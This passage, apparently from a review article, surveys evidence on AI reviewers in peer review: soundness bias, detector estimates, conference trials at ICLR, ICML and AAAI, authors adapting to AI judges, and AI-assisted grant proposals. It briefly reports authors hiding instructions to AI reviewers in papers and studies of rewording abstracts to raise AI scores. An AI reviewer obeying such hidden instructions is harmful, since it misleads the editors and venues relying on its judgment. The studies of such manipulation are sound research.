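If developers or venues can easily change what causes the emphasis on soundness, it may not last long enough to affect anyone's research. The likely sources are the model's training, the instructions in its prompt, and a developer's decision about what the reviewer is for.

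Training probably matters, because Shin and colleagues' eight models all leaned the same way despite differences in size and maker. Further training on human reviews can also make a model's scores more like a person's. Żurawicki and colleagues tested five models, including OpenReviewer, which was trained on real conference reviews. Its ratings had the most human-like spread, and that spread barely changed with the prompt. On individual papers, though, its ratings agreed with human reviewers' ratings slightly less than GPT-5's did. A model trained on human reviews could also pick up the preferences described earlier, such as marking down the most novel proposals.

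Reviewing may favour soundness because of how each criterion is judged. Lu and colleagues point out that a reviewer can check a study's design, evidence and reasoning against the paper, whereas novelty and importance depend on a changing literature and on what the field values. Better training would not remove that difference. Access to the literature might reduce it for novelty, but it is less clear what an AI could look up to learn whether a question matters.

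The prompt can greatly change an AI reviewer's scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave 93% of papers an 8 when prompted with only the conference's guidelines, but gave that score to 59% with a longer prompt. Żurawicki and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the only model they tested whose ratings of the same papers agreed meaningfully across the two prompts. The other models' scores depended more on the prompt's wording than on the paper.

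Getting a model to judge a criterion well through a prompt is harder. A model might treat the first criterion listed in a prompt as the most important. Lu and colleagues' prompt listed originality first and significance second, yet those were the two scores that carried no clear information about publication. They also tried giving GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees, which says that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. The scores for originality and significance still did not predict publication, and the overall score no longer did either. One explanation is that the guide raised $v$ for importance without raising $r$, so a judgment containing little information counted for more.

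If that is right, a venue can't make an AI reviewer reward important work just by telling it to. The reviewer would instead reward papers that seem important to it, which would encourage researchers to make grander claims in their introductions.

Some developers deliberately choose which criteria an AI reviewer emphasises. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer to assess only soundness. They consider soundness the most important and objective criterion, and left out interest and clarity as too subjective. Their training data came from about 1,000 ICLR submissions and 23,000 criticisms by people and models, after they removed every criticism not about soundness.

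Training rewarded PaperCritic for correct criticisms that threatened one of the paper's main claims, and for making as many of these as possible, but not for noticing that an idea was old. On test papers from the same set, a fairly small version outperformed much larger general-purpose models at making such criticisms. It also improved at reviewing papers from the Nature journals.

PaperCritic assesses only soundness, by design. It lists problems without giving an overall score, so how much those problems count depends on the editor or area chair who reads them.

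## Evidence from real conference reviewing

In most of the controlled comparisons, AI reviewers worked alone. At a real conference, people usually still set the scores and make the decisions. Records and trials from live reviewing can show whether AI reviewers' preferences affect which papers are accepted under these conditions.

### How common AI use is

The newest estimates come from *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026). Gusev ran two detectors of AI-written text, MELD and GigaCheck, on conference and journal reviews, setting each to flag only about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. The table shows how often they flagged test reviews of known origin, and then real reviews.

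| Reviews | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews polished by a model | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| Reviews written by five models from the paper alone | 100% | 65.6% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| PLOS journals, 2024–26 | 31.4% | 22.9% |

The two detectors give very different results for ICLR 2027, and polishing can't fully explain the gap. If MELD performs as it did in the tests, at least 38% of the reviews went beyond polishing, even if all the other reviewers used a model to polish their text. The same assumption about GigaCheck gives at most about 26%, so at least one of the detectors must perform differently on real reviews.

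Other estimates vary as much. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives that estimate for ICLR 2026, and Pangram sells the detector behind it. At ICML 2026, half of the 1,311 reviewers who answered an anonymous survey said they had used a language model. Of these, 74% said they had used it to polish their own text and 67% to help them understand the paper.

Researchers' incentives depend more on who thought of a criticism than on who worded it, and detectors are poor at telling the difference. *PeerReveal* (2026) tested this by taking reviews that a model had reworded and replacing some of their points with points from an AI-written review. When half the points came from the AI-written review, the paper's own detector labelled only 31% of the reviews as AI-generated. Other detectors' results barely changed.

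### What AI-assisted reviews talk about

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, studied 188,198 reviews from ICLR (2017–2025) and NeurIPS (2016–2024, excluding 2020). They used a trained model to label each sentence as summary or as a comment on one of seven qualities, including originality, soundness and clarity. When people checked the labels from an earlier version of the model, about 93% were correct.

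To find AI-assisted reviews, the researchers first set aside reviews that contained none of the words language models tend to overuse. They then estimated whether each remaining review looked more like human or AI text. Other researchers had designed this method to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains, so it is less reliable for classifying a single review.

Wu and colleagues compared 9,775 apparently AI-assisted reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 with the same number from ICLR 2023, written before ChatGPT came out. The AI-assisted reviews gave considerably less space to originality and clarity, and more to summary and "substance", which is roughly whether a paper has enough experiments and analysis. A similar comparison at NeurIPS, where almost all the reviews were of accepted papers, showed little change.

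The direct comparison at ICLR doesn't match the growing emphasis on clarity mentioned in the paper's abstract. Comments on clarity and soundness did peak at the conference in 2022 and 2023, which Wu and colleagues link to the early spread of language models. But ICLR published its 2023 reviews on 5 November 2022, more than three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

A change to ICLR's review form is a more likely cause. According to Gusev, the 2023 form was the only one from 2020 to 2027 with a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. Reviewers who had to fill in that field would naturally write more about novelty and clarity. ICLR dropped the field in 2024, the first year of Wu and colleagues' AI-assisted sample, so some of the fall in comments on originality would probably have happened without AI.

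Reviews from later years give weak support for a real shift. ICLR used the same text fields from 2024 to 2026. Among the problems that at least two reviewers of a paper raised, the share involving clarity, novelty or reproducibility fell from 39% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. But this figure combines three criteria, and the 2026 reviews come from an earlier stage of the review process than the others.

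The ICLR reviews partly match the controlled comparisons, in which AI reviewers stressed soundness and rarely criticised a lack of novelty. AI-assisted reviewers wrote less about originality and more about whether there were enough experiments, which most venues count as part of soundness. But by Wu and colleagues' narrower definition, they wrote no more about soundness than unassisted reviewers did, and if anything wrote less.

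Wu and colleagues also found no correlation stronger than 0.06 between how often AI-assisted reviewers mentioned a quality and the scores they gave. They take this as a sign that AI assistance has little influence on the verdict, but that doesn't follow, because a simple count of mentions doesn't separate praise from criticism. One reviewer may mention originality to praise a paper and another to criticise it, and the two cancel out in the correlation.

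### Reviewers who repeat each other

In the controlled comparisons, AI models raised the same criticisms as each other more often than human reviewers did, which could make the models' preferences easier for authors to learn. Reviewers at real conferences also repeat each other more than they used to.

Gusev used a language model to list the problems identified in each review and find which ones two reviews of the same paper shared. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

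At ICLR, the average overlap between the problems raised by two reviewers rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Each reviewer raised about as many problems as before (7.3, compared with 7.2), but the average pair shared 1.1 problems, up from 0.6. A third review added 5.5 problems that the first two had not raised, down from 6.1.

AI use seems to explain part of this. Among ICLR 2026 and 2027 papers with both kinds of review, pairs of reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged ones. Similar wording could make reviews easier to match, so Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing their points, which raised overlap by less than one percentage point. Gusev also ran the comparison on reviews from before ChatGPT, treating the 45% with the highest MELD scores as flagged, and found no such gap. This means MELD wasn't simply picking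 out reviewers who make common complaints.

But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways that MELD misses. The form also changed again, and in 2027 it asked for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which could have steered reviewers towards the same main flaws. The latest increases at other conferences were smaller, from 8.0% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 8.4% to 11.6% at ICML. AI probably contributed to the rise at ICLR, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

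Reviewers may also be converging on parts of a paper that people used to skip. Gusev cites a study by Ghosh, Saim and Jiang in which AI reviewers took more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices. In a sample of real ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms taken from appendices rose from 11% in 2026 to 28% in 2027. Conferences don't generally expect reviewers to read every appendix, so authors could once leave problems there with little risk. They now have more reason to fix them.

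### Early evidence on scores

*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of AI assistance and review scores. It compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same ICLR 2024 paper, which removes differences in quality between papers. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time, where 50% would mean that neither kind of review tended to score higher. The study also matched papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, and found that an AI-assisted review improved a paper's chance of acceptance.

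The effect on scores was small, and AI may not have caused it. Reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have been more generous or less expert to begin with. Guo found that recent models are often much harsher than their predecessors, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to whether AI use would raise or lower scores today.

### A randomised trial at ICML

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at ICML 2026 in which the organisers assigned two policies at random to avoid self-selection. One policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

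Authors had agreed to the permissive policy for 16,877 papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these to the ban and compared them with the rest.

| Outcome | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length was clearly larger than chance would explain. Area chairs also rated the reviews 0.08 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, when the rules allowed some AI use. Adjusting for length removed half of that gap.

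The organisers also randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

### What the ICML trial can rule out

Of the 732 survey respondents who said they were banned from using language models, 22.5% admitted using one anyway. The true share may be higher, because the survey left out reviewers whom the organisers had caught breaking the rules, and the most highly rated reviewers were more likely to respond.

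Some reviewers also broke the rules of the permissive policy. Of the 425 respondents under it, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 24% had asked a model for ideas for feedback or questions, and 15% had used one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. The policy didn't mention using a model to check technical correctness, which 41% had done.

Kim, Deng and colleagues checked a sample of reviews with Pangram's detector and found signs of AI in 41% of reviews of papers moved to the ban and 63% of reviews of papers that stayed under the permissive policy. The trial therefore compared two levels of AI use, rather than AI use with none. Even that difference is hard to interpret if the detector mistakes polishing for drafting. NeurIPS reports that audits put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that rate doesn't measure how much of the judgment in a review came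 from the model.

We can roughly correct for the small difference in use. Based on the published averages and spreads, the permissive policy probably changed a paper's average score by between −0.02 and +0.05 points. If that change came entirely from the extra 22% of reviews with signs of AI, AI use changed those reviews' scores by roughly −0.1 to +0.2 points on the six-point scale. The range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in Pangram's figures, but the trial is still good evidence against a large general rise or fall in scores from this kind of use.

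The calculation applies only to reviewers whose use of AI depended on the rule. It does not measure the effect of AI on reviewers who would have used it under either policy, and people who ignore a ban may be those who leave the most judgment to AI.

An average effect near zero could also hide a change in how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose AI use raised the scores of careful papers with ordinary ideas by 0.3 points and lowered the scores of original papers with thin experiments by the same amount. If the conference received equal numbers of each, the average score would stay the same and the acceptance rate might too, but different papers would get in. To detect this, the organisers would have to compare the policy's effect on different kinds of paper. The outcomes they compared were decisions, overall scores, confidence, review length and review quality.

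### AI feedback on human reviews

ICLR had already run a randomised trial of a narrower use in 2025, in which an AI system read human reviews and suggested ways to make them more constructive. *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues' summary, the study covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had received feedback found them more informative.

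This trial assigned feedback at random, so it gives stronger evidence than the text records do that AI can change what reviewers write. But the AI commented on the reviews and did not assess the papers itself. A reviewer who replaces "the experiments are weak" with a list of missing comparisons makes the review more useful without necessarily caring more about experiments. The authors would still have a much clearer idea of what to add next time.

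### An AI review for every paper

AAAI-26 went much further, in what King and Worthington call the largest deployment to date. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, for less than a dollar each. The system used GPT-5, now superseded, and reviewed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web.

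The AI review appeared in the first phase of reviewing alongside at least two human reviews. It did not replace a human reviewer and contained no score or recommendation. Senior committee members could use it when choosing which papers to send to the second phase. In that phase, authors could respond to all the reviews before the committee discussed the paper and decided. Unlike authors at most journals, they did not have to answer every point in the AI review, as Li notes.

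Authors and committee members then rated how far they agreed with statements about individual reviews, from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine qualities. The table shows their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages, averaged over all respondents.

| Quality of the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
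| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |

Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The most common written complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Responding was voluntary, and only 575 of the 3,075 author responses were about AI reviews, so the ratings may not represent authors as a whole.

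A test of the same system points to a similar weakness. Biswas and colleagues used a model to create 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted flaw. Another model then checked whether the system's review identified the flaw. The system caught 76% of flaws in correctness and 75% of flaws in evaluations, but only 57% in presentation and 45% in significance.

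This test comes close to measuring $r$, because it shows how reliably the review responds when real quality on one criterion falls. The response was weaker for significance, even though the system had a separate stage for it. On its own, that stage caught 53% of the significance flaws, but some of those were lost when the system combined its findings into one review. However, the planted significance flaws may have been harder to spot, and the test measured what the review mentioned, not a score.

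Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Because several people judge each paper, the share of papers affected could be higher. If three people read the AI review and each had an independent 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one would change their view on 36% of papers. A changed view may not change the decision, and people are not always aware of what influenced them.

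We can't tell from AAAI whether the AI reviews affected which papers were accepted. Every paper received one, so there was no comparison group. The previous year's conference is a poor substitute, because submissions had doubled since then and the committee had nearly tripled.

### Why emphasis could move without decisions

The text records suggest that AI assistance has changed what reviews discuss, while the ICML trial found almost no effect on scores or decisions. Both can be true because a reviewer can read the paper, settle on a score and only then ask a model to improve the text. The review may then have a longer summary and fewer words on originality, but the score is still the reviewer's own. ICML's permissive policy allowed this use but prohibited reviewers from handing over their judgment to a model.

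One survey respondent admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". If such changes were frequent and always in the same direction, the trial should have detected them, at least among reviewers who followed the rules.

The two kinds of evidence also come from different conferences and years. Part of the change in emphasis at ICLR probably came from its new review form, so the puzzle may be smaller than it seems. Detector errors also hide differences in both emphasis and scores, because mislabelling human reviews as AI, or the reverse, makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

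What reviews emphasise could still affect decisions through the area chair, who usually relies on them. At ICML, 75 of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey said they had used a language model for their duties. Of the 72 who described their use, 46% had used a model to combine different reviewers' views. If the model gives most space to whatever the reviews discuss most, a change in what they emphasise could affect the recommendation even when every reviewer's score stays the same. The ICML trial didn't test this, because it assigned policies to papers and reviewers but not to area chairs.

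None of these trials randomly gave some papers an AI-written review with a score and compared them with papers that had only human reviews, and none followed authors to their next paper. In 2026, the NeurIPS and EMNLP conferences set up their own experiments with AI in reviewing.

A conference could test whether AI reviews change the criteria behind its decisions by repeating AAAI's pilot with a random half of its papers. Human reviewers would score every paper's soundness and originality before anyone saw an AI review. If, among equally sound papers, originality raised the chance of acceptance less in the half with AI reviews than in the other half, the AI reviews would have reduced the weight of originality in decisions.

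## Experiments on how people adapt to an AI evaluator

Even if AI reviews left every decision unchanged, authors might change their papers because they expect an AI to judge them. They could present the work differently, add evidence, or choose a different question. Experiments and records from inside and outside science give strong evidence that people change their presentation. There is partial evidence that they add evidence, and almost none that they choose a different question.

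### Presenting oneself to an AI

The most direct experiments are about job and college applications. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told a random half that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the rest that a person would. They didn't say what the task was.

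On seven-point scales, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical than the other group did (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82). Both gaps were a little over 0.4 standard deviations, so the average person in the AI group would give a higher analytical rating than roughly two-thirds of the other group.

People describing how they would approach an imaginary task have nothing to gain or lose from their answers, so Goergen and colleagues also ran a version with a real consequence. In it, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and the ranking decided who could join a real research pool. If someone mixes the two kinds evenly, the ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 18, which was the median for people assessed by a person. The median for people assessed by an algorithm was 16, meaning they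 placed the analytical attributes two places higher in total. The effect was small but in the same direction as the other results. A pilot with 278 freelancers applying for an event-planning job also found an effect in that direction, although the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

Small shifts can change who gets selected. In another of the studies, participants described themselves twice, several days apart. If an employer had required a score of at least 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. Some of them might have reached that score on a second attempt anyway, since people don't answer identically each time.

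Participants knew nothing about this particular assessor, so they were responding to their assumptions about AI. When the researchers asked people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed, and they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human assessor.

Authors who already assume that an AI reviewer gives the most weight to rigor could start tailoring their papers to that reviewer before they have learned anything from its reviews, even if the assumption is wrong.

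People adapt less to an AI evaluator when a person makes the final decision. In a three-way comparison, the median sum of analytical ranks was 20 under human assessment, 18 under AI assessment, and 19 when an AI did the early assessment and a person made the final decision. Most conferences that use AI reviewers are closest to this combined arrangement.

### Effort under an AI judge

People may also work differently when they know an AI will judge the result. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30%. They randomly assigned each worker either a human judge or ChatGPT and told the worker which it was. Afterwards, both kinds of judge graded all the captions.

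| Outcome | Workers with a human judge | Workers with ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from human graders, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers with ChatGPT as their judge wrote more and pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them used outside tools. Pasting also accounts for the time they saved. ChatGPT gave about half a point more for every extra 100 characters, so the extra length should have raised its grades by about 0.1 points, but they were 0.27 points lower.

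The human graders rewarded length twice as strongly, which helps explain why they gave this group slightly higher grades. Among captions of equal length, they too preferred those written for a human judge. That comparison is less reliable than the rest because the type of judge affected how much people wrote, so matching captions by length partly undoes the random assignment.

Almog and colleagues suggest that pride plays a part. Workers with a human judge said a high score made them happier than workers with an AI judge did (4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09). If scientists feel the same way, AI reviewing could reduce their effort on every criterion, whatever weights the AI uses. But scientists have more reason to keep trying, because they put their names on their papers and their colleagues read them.

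### Companies that write for machines

Caption writers spent about 75 minutes on the whole experiment, whereas companies have had years to adapt to automated readers, with far more money at stake. Companies listed in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports, and many investors now use software to read them. Automated downloads of these reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

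Companies that expected more automated downloads wrote filings that were easier for software to process. A one standard deviation increase in expected automated downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability.

A stronger test comes from 2011, when Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that tend to be negative in financial documents. Trading software came to rely on the list. Until then, companies with many automated readers and companies with few had followed similar trends in their use of these words. After 2011, companies with many automated readers cut back on the listed words relative to companies with few. Cao and colleagues found no such change in the use of words on an older, general-purpose list.

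Nobody randomly assigned automated readers to companies, but it is hard to see why else companies would drop the words on one list just after its publication but not those on the other. Similarly, after Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, filings became less negative as measured by BERT, especially at companies whose investors used more AI.

Companies made larger changes when they would soon need outside finance, and smaller ones when they faced a higher risk of being sued. Authors face a similar limit where people still review their papers, because a human reviewer may object to an exaggerated claim that an AI accepts. The study measured how companies wrote and spoke, so it doesn't show whether any of them ran their business differently.

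### How much rewording gains

Authors have a reason to write for AI reviewers only if doing so raises their ratings. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. AI reviewers then rated about 38% of the papers significantly higher. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT-5.4 Mini.

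These figures somewhat overstate how well rewording worked. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of rewording on each paper and counted the best result. Each kind had a 5% chance of passing their significance test by luck, so up to about 14% of papers could have passed without any real effect. The average gains also exclude papers that failed the test. If those papers gained nothing, the average gain over all 80 was about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. For comparison, the three larger models in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study each gave accepted ICLR papers a median rating two points higher than rejected ones.

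Rewording worked less well on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Four gained significantly with the Gemini reviewer and one with the GPT reviewer. The abstract makes up a smaller part of these longer papers.

Where rewording did work, the AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, even though the experiments hadn't changed. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, easy gains in appearance like this can replace real work.

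A larger study, *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), found a weaker effect. It used the open model Qwen3.6-35B to review and edit 984 computational linguistics submissions. The model also scored the unedited papers again, because an AI reviewer can give the same paper different scores.

| Version of the paper | Higher score | Same score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
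| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Edits that could include invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The 36% figure overstates the effect of superficial edits, since 27% of papers scored higher with no edits. Overall, the edits raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and by 0.32 among rejected papers. Allowing the model to invent evidence gave no further advantage, perhaps because it seldom did so.

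In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite ICLR papers in full and found an average gain of 0.45 points. Hatzel and colleagues point out that the editing instructions may have allowed changes of substance. They used a similar prompt without the parts that might lead to such changes and found no significant gain.

None of the three studies tested whether human reviewers also preferred the new versions. If the edits made papers clearer, part of the gain was deserved. The AI reviewers were small models or ones that companies have since replaced, and similar edits may have less effect on current models.

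Even a small gain is a strong incentive when it takes little time or money. Li and colleagues spent about five minutes and $1 on each conference paper. If many authors do the same, papers may start to read alike. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals.

Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

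### Adding evidence

The best evidence that AI feedback leads scientists to do more research comes from Google's Paper Assistant Tool. It checks a manuscript's proofs, experiments and arguments and suggests improvements, but gives no score. In January 2026 it gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML deadline. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report what 869 survey respondents said about it:

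- 87% said the tool had made their paper clearer.
- Of those whose papers contained theory, 35% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.
- Of those whose papers contained experiments, 31% said it had prompted them to run new ones.

Many authors did more than edit the text, although improvements in clarity were much more common than new experiments. Some changes were large. One author who used the tool before STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, said that fixing a bug it found meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical content.

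The survey received fewer than one response for every five papers, and people who had acted on the feedback may have been more likely to reply. If no one who skipped the survey ran new experiments, the true share could be as low as about 6%. There was also no comparison group to show whether some authors would have run the same experiments without the tool. The conference's organisers and Google researchers who had helped build the tool reported the results together.

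The two published accounts differ on the share of respondents who found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The retrospective reports 73%, while *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports 91%, from 733 responses. Both give the same figures for theory gaps and new experiments.

Only 65% of ICML respondents considered the AI feedback mostly or entirely factual, so some authors may have spent time on problems that didn't exist. Jayaram and colleagues also warn that such tools can remove a paper's obvious flaws and make it look stronger than it is, leaving human reviewers with more work to tell good papers from weak ones.

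The tool also gave authors private advice rather than judging their papers. Reviewers never saw the feedback, and authors may have fixed their proofs simply because they wanted them to be right. Still, one author praised the tool for raising issues that reviewers might question, which suggests that some were preparing for review.

The new experiments must have been quick, because authors had at most a few weeks before the deadline. In machine learning, that can be enough to compare a method with one more competitor. In a field where an extra experiment means growing cells or recruiting patients, following the same advice would take much longer, and authors might reword the claim instead.

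An earlier trial shows even less about what authors did. At NeurIPS 2024, authors submitted 234 papers to an AI assistant that checked their answers to the conference's checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that over 70% of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards said they would change their paper or their checklist answers. They may not have made those changes, and authors can correct a checklist answer without adding evidence to the paper.

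AI feedback on papers is becoming routine. NeurIPS offered Google's tool to authors in 2026, and ICLR followed in September. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, announced the ICLR offer, which let each eligible author have one paper checked for free. Surveys about a single paper can't show whether authors plan their next study differently.

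### Choosing a different question

None of these studies gave anyone a real choice of research question. The caption writers were given their photographs, Google's tool read nearly finished manuscripts, and the rewording studies were designed to keep the research the same.

The only hint about how AI assessment might change scientists' choice of projects comes from an exploratory part of one study by Goergen and colleagues. Participants rated their creativity, risk-taking, effort, and attention to ethical and social considerations lower under AI assessment than under human assessment. If scientists' choice of projects shifted in the same way, they would choose safer and less original ones.

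That goes well beyond the data. Someone who plays down their appetite for risk in an application may still take just as many risks. The drop also covered effort and ethics, so people may have expected an AI to give little credit for anything except analysis, rather than to penalise bold ideas in particular.

The experiments were also too short. They lasted hours or days, while a scientist may work on the same question for years, and Myers found that getting scientists to change questions is expensive. Testing this link would require telling a randomly chosen group of scientists, before they decide what to propose, that an AI will judge their next proposal. Without such an experiment, the closest evidence is how the topics of real proposals have changed, which could have many causes besides AI reviewers.

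## Records of what researchers propose and study

In some records, work that involves more AI covers more familiar topics. But these are records of scientists who used AI to write or do research. Officially, people still judged the work, so AI evaluation is unlikely to be the main cause of any shift so far.

### Proposals written with AI

The most detailed study of proposals is *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained every proposal that two large American universities had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with start dates from 2021 to 2025, roughly 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to NSF. These include rejected proposals, which outsiders rarely see. They also collected the public abstracts of all grants the agencies awarded over the same period, about 74,000 from NIH and 57,000 from NSF.

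To measure AI writing, they took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then expand it again. This gave them typical word frequencies for human sentences, $P$, and for AI-modified sentences, $Q$. For each later abstract, they found the share $\alpha$ that makes the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

fit its words best. From 2023, abstracts split into one group with almost no sign of AI and another with $\alpha$ around 10–15%.

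Their other measure, distinctiveness, is how much an abstract differs in meaning from recent work in the same pool. Qian and colleagues used a language model to represent each abstract as a point in a space where texts on similar subjects are close together. They then calculated the abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked it from 0 to 100 among abstracts from its own year.

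The researchers compared each investigator's grants with the same investigator's other grants, so lasting differences in ability or taste between investigators can't explain the results. When AI use was high (the 75th percentile), distinctiveness was about 5 percentile points lower for NSF awards and 4 points lower for NIH awards than when AI use was low (the 25th percentile). Submitted proposals showed the same pattern, so reviewers' choices alone can't explain it.

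AI rewriting might make texts look alike even when the ideas differ. To check this, Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive the 2021 abstracts were before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The average hardly changed, so the difference probably lies in what the proposals are about, or at least in which parts of the project they describe.

That doesn't mean AI changed the ideas, because a scientist may write a bold proposal alone and use a chatbot for a routine one. Comparing each investigator's proposals with one another doesn't rule this out. Proposals with more AI text also didn't differ more from the investigator's earlier proposals. Scientists seem to have stayed in their own lines of work while moving closer to what the agency had just funded, which fits Myers's finding that changing topics is expensive.

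Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes the AI-assisted proposals as less novel. Distinctiveness is only a rough measure of novelty, since a proposal can contain a new idea about a subject the agency already funds heavily. Distinctiveness is also ranked within each year, so its average stays near 50 even if the whole pool changes. The results compare heavier and lighter AI use but don't show whether the agencies' portfolios have narrowed overall.

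The results also depend somewhat on the detector. When Qian and colleagues rebuilt it with Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that GPT-3.5 better matches what applicants used in 2023, which is reasonable but hard to check. Naser (2026) gives another reason for caution in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, a study of 221,425 award abstracts. Words that language models overuse became much more common after ChatGPT's release, but at NSF and the British funder UKRI they have since fallen well below their 2024–25 peaks. Applicants may be using AI less, or newer models may write differently.

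### Which proposals won

Going from low to high AI use was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding at NIH, but with no detectable difference at NSF. NIH grants with more AI text in their abstracts produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but no clear increase in highly cited papers.

The NIH funding result appears only when each investigator's proposals are compared with one another. When the analysis controlled only for year, field and the amount requested, the link was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. Perhaps the scientists who use AI most would otherwise win funding less often, which would hide an advantage from AI in the simpler comparison. The fuller model also counts a proposal once for each investigator and field, so proposals from large teams have more influence on the result.

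Human reviewers could have produced this gain. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says that, to the team's knowledge, both agencies rely on human peer review. Qian speculates that NIH's reviewers favour incremental projects they expect to yield several papers. That would fit the weight NIH reviewers have long given to a proposal's approach. But the study didn't test whether the less distinctive proposals were the ones that gained. NSF proposals with more AI text were also less distinctive, and they were funded no more often.

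### The range of published research

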